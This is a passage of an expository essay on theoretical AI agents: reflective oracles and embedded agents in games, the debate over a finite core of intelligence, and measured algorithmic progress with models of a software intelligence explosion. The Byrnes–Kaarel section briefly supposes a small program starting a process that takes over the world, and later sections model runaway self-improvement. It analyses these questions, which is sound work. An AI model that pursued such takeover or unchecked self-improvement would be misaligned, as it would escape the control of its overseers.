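Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, found that the paper had not correctly stated or proved a solution for Kalai and Lehrer's own setting, and they supplied one. If the players know their payoffs, see all moves, and use a suitable prior over the oracle class, their play in a repeated game eventually comes within any chosen margin of Nash equilibrium play.

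If the players do not know the rules, this can fail. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher that repeats heads, heads, tails while the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but both have dogmatic priors under which any change probably leads to zero reward forever. Neither tests the alternatives, even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

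Agents that use Thompson sampling do test them. In any computable game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within a chosen margin of the best reply tends to 1. At the start, the agents need not know the rules or even that other players exist.

These strategies are not computable, as we would expect from the matching-pennies argument, but they can be limit computable. Leike and colleagues describe a program that builds the oracle's answers one question at a time, checks them for contradictions by running the programs those questions are about for a limited number of steps, and backtracks when it finds one. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction from two possible actions to any finite number.

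The more serious problem is that all the agents must use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that somebody would in effect have to design all the agents centrally to make them compatible. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle can consistently answer that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they crash, even though each made the best choice given its own oracle's answers.

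Wyeth and colleagues agree that this assumption is hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is less troubling when an agent uses the oracle only to predict itself. AIQI, for example, can use an oracle to meet the condition that its mixtures contain a correct predictor of its own returns, although *A Model-Free Universal AI* notes that it must then be able to break ties at random.

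### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents discussed so far treat their own policy as separate from the world they are learning about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Each of its agents has a prior over whole universes, which are rules that generate the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent also updates its beliefs after its own actions, so those actions can be evidence about the rest of the world, including agents that resemble it.

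This matters most in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. With the payoffs above, an agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice expects the two to match, so it cooperates, expecting 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

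The copy need not be exact. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability s, it expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from defecting. Cooperating is better if s is above 0.75. An agent that is 80 percent sure it faces a copy, and otherwise expects the other player to choose by coin toss, has s = 0.9, so it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

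This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only an action's effects, so it defects, because its choice does not cause its copy's. Two agents with the same beliefs and goals can therefore disagree about which action is best if they use different decision theories. The paper adopts the evidential theory partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation, and partly because it fits current AI models, which predict sequences of actions and observations together.

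The paper introduces two corresponding equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. An embedded equilibrium uses the true similarities instead. The main results are:

- In repeated games, embedded agents whose priors contain a grain of truth come within any chosen margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.
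- In more general worlds, where agents may see different things and do not know how rewards arise, they approach a weaker subjective equilibrium in which their private histories may be correlated.
- A suitable prior exists. The paper constructs one with reflective oracles and another with a new device, the "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.
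- A universal prior that favours simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but an agent and its copy take little more than 1,000.

Having Solomonoff's predictor forecast the agent's actions as well isn't enough. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the behavior of an agent that plans with such a predictor is outside the predictor's class, so the grain of truth is missing again.

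The convergence results also allow an agent to be wrong about how similar another agent is to it. An agent that always cooperates never finds out what the other would have done in a round where it defected. It might cooperate because it wrongly believes that the other would have defected too, and nothing it observes would correct that belief.

### When the truth is not on the list

Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, seeks guarantees for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world and leave the rest open. For a matcher, one such hypothesis is that the opponent shows heads with a probability of at least 0.6 in every round, which leaves open how the opponent chooses. The agent plans as if an imaginary adversary, "Murphy", will pick the worst possibility the hypothesis allows. By always showing heads, it wins at least 60 percent of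 rounds on average if the hypothesis is true, even against an opponent far too complex to simulate. The strength of the guarantee depends on the regularities the agent can find, because a hypothesis that leaves nearly everything open supports only a weak guarantee. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reports an analysis of learning rates for a generalised slot-machine problem, and in 2023 still listed the extension to full reinforcement learning as future work.

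### Best against whom?

Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma faces one of two opponents, both of which cooperate in the first round. The loyal opponent keeps cooperating until the player defects, then defects forever. The ruthless opponent cooperates forever if the player defected in the first round, and defects forever if the player cooperated. The table shows the highest discounted average reward the player can still get after each first move, with γ = 0.9.

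| Player's first move | Loyal opponent | Ruthless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Defect | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The player has to move before it can tell the opponents apart, so no policy is best against both. This is the problem of the two levers, except that the opponent's memory makes the mistake permanent. Unlimited computation and a shared oracle do not help, because both opponents are simple programs and the only thing the player doesn't know is which one it faces.

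We can still define standards that don't depend on the opponent. One is the reward a player can guarantee against anybody. In matching pennies, a player can guarantee winning half the rounds on average by tossing a coin. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed reward is 1, but securing it requires always defecting, which gives up the 2 available against a loyal opponent. Another standard is to eventually play close to the best reply, as Thompson sampling does. But as with the levers, either row of the table would meet this standard.

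If "best" means earning the most reward from the start, the definition has to include an assumption about which opponents are likely. In this example, cooperating first is better only if the probability of facing the loyal opponent is more than roughly 70 percent.

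## Is there one finite core of learning, or do ways of thinking improve without end?

An agent that plays many such games can learn which opponents are common. It can also learn better ways to learn, as people did when they invented writing, algebra and the controlled experiment. Kaarel argued in *An Advent of Thought* (2025) that there is no end to finding better ways to think. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might copy the brain's way of learning, replied that one finite algorithm can find all of them.

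### Problems that never run out

Kaarel calls a problem infinite if, after any finite amount of progress, more remains to be done than anyone has done so far. Proving a particular conjecture and building a house are finite problems. Kaarel's main examples of infinite problems are mathematics as a whole, inventing useful technology, and working out how to think.

For Kaarel, a problem needs more than an endless supply of work to count as infinite. Kaarel imagines someone in a locked room who earns a point every day by pressing a button. There is always another day, but pressing the button soon stops being a challenge. So each remaining piece of a problem has to be weighted by its importance or novelty. If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, Kaarel does not count the problem as infinite, because they add up to only 2 and the first ten make up 99.9 percent of the total.

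If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that the second million pieces together add less than the first piece. An infinite problem can therefore have steeply diminishing returns. Kaarel accepts that intelligence might grow in a burst and then much more slowly.

Kaarel leaves open how to set the weights, and admits that mathematics is finite for someone who wants only one theorem. Kaarel also gives little argument that mathematics is infinite, relying mainly on a sense that far more remains to be understood than people have understood so far. For most purposes, it would be enough to make the weaker claim that more will always remain than anyone could work out in the lifetime of this universe.

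### From mathematics to thinking

Kaarel then argues that if mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to do it. A concept such as a vector space is both an object of study and a tool for proving other things, so an endless supply of concepts suggests an endless supply of tools. Mathematicians think in much the same way as other people, so the question of how to think must be infinite too.

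The first step fails if doing mathematics means only eventually proving every theorem. A short program can list all valid proofs in a formal system, so a single finite method gives endless theorems. Kaarel also considers a stricter definition, under which a problem is infinite only if no finite method handles it well. This makes the step true by definition, but then calling mathematics infinite assumes the conclusion.

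The argument works better if it is about speed. Listing proofs one by one is too slow to be practical, and a good concept can make a theorem's proof feasible to find. Blum's artificial problems allow endless speedups, but in theory Hutter's single fixed program comes close to the speed of every provably fast program on large enough inputs. So endless theorems do not guarantee endless useful speedups, and a limited set of tools might be enough to find new theorems about as fast as any real machine could.

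Kaarel also considers the objection that a finite program could already do mathematics, since the universe probably has a finite description and contains mathematicians. Kaarel answers that such a process keeps reprogramming itself and therefore isn't a fixed method, but concedes that this idea needs to be more precise. Much of the dispute with Byrnes depends on this idea. A program that rewrites its own memory never changes the rules of the computer it runs on, so we can describe it as having one method or many.

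In the essay's section *general intelligence is not that definite*, Kaarel also objects to calling real minds "computable approximations" of ideals such as AIXI. An approximate universal predictor might forecast the weather by way of a species that evolves, develops language and physics, builds computers and writes simulations. Calling this an "approximation" leaves out everything that made the forecast good. This criticism seems right, especially since Sterkenburg showed that every computable predictor approximates the ideal on some universal machine.

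Kaarel concludes that a system with a fixed, well-understood structure will either make no progress, even with as much computing power as would fit in the galaxy, or develop methods that its designers do not understand, even though they understand its starting program.

### Byrnes's finite algorithm

Byrnes accepts that there may be endless concepts to learn and endless strategies for thinking, including strategies for choosing strategies. But he thinks a finite, understandable learning algorithm can find all of them, and that the human genome builds one. On this view, no mathematics is permanently beyond people, except for mundane reasons such as having too few neurons to hold it all in mind.

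Byrnes makes a fuller case for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and Byrnes believes it starts out with random settings and learns from there. The genome is also small. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, cites estimates that it holds 200 to 800 million bits of useful information (25 to 100 megabytes), which has to cover the whole body. Yet people with brains of this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

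This is strong evidence that a finite program can learn a great deal, but weaker evidence that the program is simple or understandable, because nobody has written it down. Byrnes agrees that nobody knows how the cortex works. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. If so, even a simple learning rule might depend on many inherited instructions about what to learn.

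Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* raised the related objection that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations. One reply was that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, yet people who copy a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. Another reader pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, though it took years of research to find. A simple core could therefore exist and still be hard to find.

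Byrnes does not claim there is one best learning algorithm. Suppose a learner has seen A and B followed by C 72 times, and then sees A and B without C twice. How strongly it should expect C next time depends on how regular and stable its world is, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. With one setting the learner remembers details better, while with another it generalises better or uses less energy. Byrnes thinks a wide range of settings would be good enough for superintelligence, much as a Bayesian's prior stops mattering after enough observations.

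The comparison with priors works for prediction, but a poor prior can stop an agent such as AIXI from ever exploring. Byrnes's range of good settings must therefore exclude learners that explore too little, and perhaps those that explore recklessly.

### A perfect AlphaZero

Byrnes's main example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It was far better than any human even though nobody found its best possible settings. Byrnes says that if perfect settings had cut its training from 40 million games to 20 million, they would have saved only about 12 hours.

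The actual saving would have been even smaller. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that the chess run took about 44 million games and nine hours, so halving it would have saved less than five hours. AlphaZero's settings also did not need to be exact. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which was adjusted to the number of legal moves. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none.

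But the training was quick only because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. A single chip would have taken about five years to do nine hours of this work, so halving the work would have saved two and a half years. AlphaZero also had an easy kind of world to learn, since its designers gave it the rules and trained a separate copy for each game.

The example also compares two versions of the same design, and differences between designs can be much larger. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its neural network made up for the nearly thousandfold difference in speed by directing the search towards promising moves. A single factor of two may not matter much, but twenty such factors multiply to about a million. Byrnes's example supports the claim that exact settings are unimportant, but not the claim that few large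 improvements remain once a learner works well.

### Newborns and the laws of physics

Kaarel answers that we should ask how quickly a system can prove things, rather than whether it can prove them eventually. A program that tries every string of symbols will eventually find any proof that exists, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Evolution "pretty much cannot even invent wheels", so it is unlikely to have given newborns anything close to the best method for doing mathematics.

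Kaarel also questions whether a person has one fixed learning algorithm. Much of what people use to learn, such as language, is absent at birth. Galaxies and living things developed from the starting state of the universe under the laws of physics, but an explanation that gives only these leaves out how stars form and how evolution works. Kaarel suspects that, similarly, knowing a newborn's learning algorithm would tell us the conditions in which better ways of thinking can develop, but little about how they develop.

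This comparison goes too far for someone who wants to build a mind. The laws of physics took billions of years to produce life, while a newborn's brain reliably produces a competent adult within about twenty years, given other people to learn from. Someone who had the newborn's algorithm could run it without understanding every method it later learns. Kaarel agrees that creating an artificial newborn mind is a finite problem, and imagines running one at 100 times human speed. At that speed, it could grow up in about ten weeks.

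Kaarel's view explains human progress more convincingly. If the first farmers and today's rocket engineers have essentially the same brain design, as Byrnes says, the design cannot explain why the engineers can do so much more. The difference comes from methods and knowledge that people accumulated in between. The inherited algorithm does explain why humans, unlike chimpanzees, could accumulate them.

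### Improvement without limit

In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether there is a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and called this hypothetical level "universality". The ability to create an equal is not enough, because people might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another, without any of them being more intelligent than the last. Hall also separates universality from speed, since a faster computer can run the same limited program.

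Hall gives several arguments against universality. Animals learn, but chimpanzees would never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked. Early programs that tried to improve themselves, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, made progress at first and then stalled. A learner also needs strong assumptions to learn quickly, but these restrict what it can learn.

Hall thinks the scientific community is the best argument on the other side. Individual scientists can get stuck in their assumptions, but the community tries many different ones and can replace those that fail. It has also learned things that contradict human instincts, for example that the ground is the surface of a moving planet. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

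A few centuries of progress cannot show that it will never reach a limit. A commenter on Kaarel's essay adds that people might be unable even to conceive of the ideas they are missing, just as we do not see our own visual blind spot. Still, the history of science shows that a group can keep improving its methods while its members' brains stay the same. This fits both Byrnes's fixed algorithm and Kaarel's changing methods. Hall infers that any universal learner could eventually understand whatever another can, so machines would differ from people only in speed and capacity. On Kaarel's view, speed could be the difference that matters.

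Raj argues instead that no efficient universal learner exists. An agent can learn a set of goals efficiently only if it starts with suitable building blocks, which Raj calls "Microconcepts". It can acquire blocks it lacks only by making changes blindly and testing them, as evolution does. Raj therefore doubts that an AI could rapidly create a series of ever more powerful successors.

Raj assumes, for illustration, that an agent with the right 400 million bits can learn in 25 years what an average person learns in that time. Evolving those bits from nothing would take about 170 million years, even with a billion agents running at once. This estimate assumes that each improvement may require finding the right combination of 30 bits. If 10 bits were enough, total testing would fall by a factor of about 350,000.

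Raj presents these principles as hypotheses and leaves open whether P ≠ NP would imply them. They face a problem with prediction, because Raj does not take into account how much computation a learner uses. A short program could run every program of up to 400 million bits for a fixed time and predict each yes-or-no outcome by a majority vote of those that have been right so far. This would take an impossible amount of computation, but nothing else rules it out. If one of those programs is always right, the same halving argument as for Solomonoff's predictor limits the learner to about 400 million mistakes, even though it started with no knowledge of its world.

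The thesis is more plausible for agents that act, because a wrong guess may rule out only one possibility, as when guessing a password. But the thesis does little to refute Byrnes, who thinks the genome already supplies what people need. Raj offers no way to tell in advance which goals a given set of building blocks covers. People learned to build rockets without evolving further, so the human set must cover far more than our ancestors needed.

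### What would favour each side

Byrnes and Kaarel agree that a finite program could start a process that goes far beyond human abilities. Kaarel is "pretty sure" that a suitable 1,000-line program on a 2024 laptop with internet access could start a process that takes over the world. Neither believes there is a single best learning algorithm. They disagree about how much there is to gain once somebody has a good one, and how much that algorithm explains about the mind that develops from it.

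Kaarel gives this view of thinking a 0.93 probability of being broadly right, but admits that it doesn't easily explain why there is "a unity to being good at things". If intelligence were just many separate methods, we might expect skill in one field to be less related to skill in others. A common core would explain the connection more easily.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a program trained from scratch on about one gaming graphics card could reach human level, and that once this kind of AI did anything impressive, superintelligence would take at most about 30 more person-years of research. Byrnes's view would be strongly supported if such a program appeared, learned everything from language to engineering without redesign, and gained little from later changes to its learning rule. Kaarel's view would gain support if learners kept finding methods that made them many times faster,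 while copies restricted to the original methods fell further behind.

Language models provide mixed evidence so far. Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools and never become autonomous researchers, but a Claude model found the core of a 3-SAT algorithm unaided, which counts against that prediction. The discovery is still consistent with a finite core of learning, because a finite training procedure produced the model. It may also support Byrnes's more general claim that many different learning algorithms are good enough. And it fits Kaarel's dilemma, because engineers understand the training program much better than the methods the model has learned.

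*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), also by Byrnes, collects estimates that the computation language models need for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Kaarel could take this as a sign that better methods keep coming. Byrnes argues that such gains come from language models' heavy reliance on data and computation, and that brain-like AI would not need a similar series of improvements.

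A direct test would freeze one learner's algorithm, let another learner change its own, and compare them over time. But the frozen learner could still discover a better way to learn, store it in memory and follow it, as a person does after studying statistics. Byrnes could describe this as the same algorithm acquiring knowledge, while Kaarel could describe it as a new way of thinking. The experimenters would therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as part of the algorithm.

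## What would diminishing returns in algorithms look like, and has AI reached them?

Engineers mostly measure how much computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. In AI, this amount has fallen year after year. It could stop falling because no better method exists, because better methods improve only slightly on current ones, or because finding them takes more resources than they are worth.

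### Sorting a million items

Suppose a program has to sort a list and can only compare two items at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons distinguish only four, so every method needs at least three comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, never needs more than three, so no method can have a better worst case for three items.

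A million items have 1,000,000! possible orders (the product of all whole numbers up to a million). Every method that sorts them by comparing pairs therefore needs at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.49 million, comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs about 18.95 million. Better methods may exist, but they can save at most 2.5 percent of those comparisons.

Whether that saving is worth looking for depends on how much a company spends on comparisons. A company that spends $1 million a year could save at most $25,000 a year, so a $500,000 research project would take at least 20 years to pay for itself. If the company spent $1 billion a year, the same project could pay for itself in about a week. Cheaper research has the same effect as a larger budget, so this kind of limit can change even if the possible methods stay the same.

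The minimum of 18.49 million also applies only to methods that compare items. If the items are six-digit numbers, a program can sort them into ten piles by their last digit, then by the digit before it, and so on. The list is in order after six passes, which take six million placements and no comparisons.

Nobody has proved a minimum nearly as tight for learning or for acting in the world. Blum's speedup theorem shows that some artificial problems have no fastest program, and even a widely trusted minimum, such as the one proposed by the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is unproven and could be wrong. We therefore have to rely on measurements to judge how close AI is to its limits.

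### Effective compute

An AI developer can train a better model by using more computation or by using computation better. Researchers combine the two in one quantity:

effective compute = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a reference method. If a new method needs 10²⁴ operations to match what the reference method does with 10²⁵, its efficiency is 10, and its training run has an effective compute of 10²⁵.

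In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The usual score for its predictions, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

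Part of the loss is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of effective compute. Suppose it is proportional to effective compute to the power of −0.05. Ten times the efficiency then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The table compares this with two steeper exponents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of −0.093 and cites −0.154 from earlier work with different data.

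| Exponent | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the efficiency | Gain in efficiency needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | About 1,000,000 times |
| 0.093 | 19% | About 1,700 times |
| 0.154 | 30% | About 90 times |

With any of these exponents, each tenfold gain in efficiency removes the same percentage of the remaining loss, so each lowers the loss by less than the one before. Returns therefore diminish even if engineers find every tenfold gain as easily as the last. Whether the gains become harder to find is a separate question.

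### When AI does the research

A standard equation from the economics of growth describes the cost of discovery. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research input, such as researchers' work and computation for experiments, then

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant, λ determines how much extra research input helps, and β determines how much harder past progress makes further gains. For example, if β is 1 and research input stays the same, the growth rate of efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles.

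For A to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. So λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A, which gives

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R) = λ/β

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, uses this ratio, r, to estimate how steep the diminishing returns are. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many models predict an explosion in AI progress if r is high enough.

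To see why, suppose AI systems take over the research and run on a fixed stock of hardware. If their efficiency doubles, the same hardware can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

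| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 511 years |

With r = 2, the equation predicts infinite efficiency in less than 21 months. This is impossible, so r would have to fall as better methods ran out or became too hard to find. The equation also assumes that research input rises in step with efficiency. If experiments need more hardware, or if people still have to make some decisions, input will rise more slowly and the threshold for r will be higher.

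### About sixfold a year

Measuring efficiency over many years is difficult because a test that challenges today's models is hopeless for older ones, while a test that suits older models is too easy for today's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by fitting one formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(s · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent, which is 50 percent when C equals D. Because many models took several of the same tests, the formula can also compare models that have no test in common. The research organisation Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

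Ho and colleagues looked at three families of LLaMA models to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. Models within each family shared a training recipe but differed in size, so any differences in their capability should come from computation. On average, C rose by 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. Among the leading models, C also rose by about 0.297 a year for reasons other than computation. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

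These estimates are very uncertain. The first two families give 5 and 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. They also assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale of computation, because they had too little data to test this.

On this scale, using ten times the computation raises a model's capability score by about 0.39, regardless of how much computation it used before. That is roughly two thirds of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by a smaller absolute amount but adds the same amount to the capability score, so the same gain looks different depending on which measure is used.

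### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains are the same at every scale. They started from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older ones to see how much more computation it needed. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and different schedules for adjusting the learning rate made almost no difference.

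They also compared the full modern design with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. The gains from the separate improvements multiply to 21.7, but the modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, because the improvements partly overlap. Even after including published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scales.

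Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that matter more as computation grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to transformers made training 352 times as efficient, and that dividing computation better between larger models and more data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of a total gain of 3,360 times. But the largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the large figures depend on a long extrapolation.

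The gain from a new method can grow without any further discovery. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−0.08 with an old method and as C^−0.10 with a new one, where C is now physical computation. The new method needs only C^0.8 to match the old method at C, so its advantage is a factor of C^0.2. That advantage grows about fourfold whenever training budgets grow a thousandfold.

The measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. These models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about a factor of two. A company could therefore measure rapid progress against an old method even if its current methods were not improving.

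If most gains depend on scale, a limit on computation would also slow algorithmic progress. It would make existing improvements less valuable and new ones harder to discover, because a method that excels at large scales may look mediocre in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain in ten years, while Moore's law would have brought a 32-fold gain.

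### Better algorithms or better data?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), podcaast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They combined methods from some years with data from others, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data increased efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so together they increased efficiency about 44-fold, a little less than doubling every year.

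Ho and colleagues count both as algorithmic progress because their training recipes include the data. But better data is not a better learning algorithm. If the proportions were similar for leading models, learning algorithms themselves would have improved much more slowly than sixfold a year.

Patel and Han warn that the proportions may well differ. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from carefully selected data. Many changes in model design were also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and a test at 10¹⁹ operations does not measure that benefit.

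Data could also run out, even if ideas about algorithms don't. The internet is limited, and engineers can filter a fixed collection only so many times before they have little left to gain. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can make up for this, and they have no particular reason to think progress will stall. They cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many improvements to data by training models on different data and comparing the results. Progress on data might then speed up as research becomes cheaper.

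### Is r above or below 1?

We can use these figures for a rough calculation of r. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1 times a year. If research input grew equally fast, sixfold annual gains would imply

r = ln 6 / ln 4.1 ≈ 1.27

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate gains of only 2.1 times a year, which implies an r of about 0.53. The top of Ho and colleagues' range, 50 times a year, implies an r of about 2.8, and the bottom implies 0. The nonzero values would be higher if research input grew more slowly than training runs. The evidence therefore does not settle whether automated research would speed up or stall.

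Davidson points out that these estimates of r are also too high if some gains depend on scale. In recent years, companies discovered a method and then trained much larger models with it, which increased its measured benefit. AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of hardware could not scale up in this way. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the efficiency gain seems to be 3.3 times. But if the company uses the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, as in 2025, the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, so the gain at constant scale is 2.5 times.

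Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over such short periods, and concludes that scale dependence is probably not a significant obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But in this example the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.27 to 0.97, just below the threshold of 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to settle the question.

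### A flat stretch that ended

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026), argues that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding advances in AI, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. It reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that OpenAI had kept out of their training.

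*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, so the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year. Since then, the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year, so this probability has risen by about 17 percent a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better on perplexity than GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Before that drop, in late 2025, someone who saw only the loss curve might have concluded that pretraining had reached its limits.

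The models had also become much more capable during the flat stretch. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by comparing loss with capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

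The main reason is reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and teaches models to solve problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. So returns can diminish in one part of training while another part improves rapidly. But some of that improvement requires extra computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation but made the models considerably more expensive to run.

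It is less clear how much of the recent fall in OpenAI's loss comes from better algorithms. Raschka wants to see the loss plotted against the computation used in training, since more computation could also explain the fall. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because the sample was small and OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, and that measures of capability did not accelerate as much.

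Anthropic has provided more direct evidence of better methods. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. Outsiders had assumed larger training runs, so an estimate based on their figures would credit computation with gains that came from better methods. Anthropic's models also continue to improve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's data, describes an unreleased model from November that has a much lower loss than earlier ones and is significantly more capable than the best model Anthropic had released.

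AI had therefore not reached the point of diminishing returns by December 2026, at least for companies that can train very large models. Some parts of the design may be close to it. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better versions of the usual components improve a small transformer only slightly.

### Has AI sped up its own development?

The equation predicts that progress will accelerate if AI does the research and r is high enough. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Google was automating some parts of the work, but humans were still involved.

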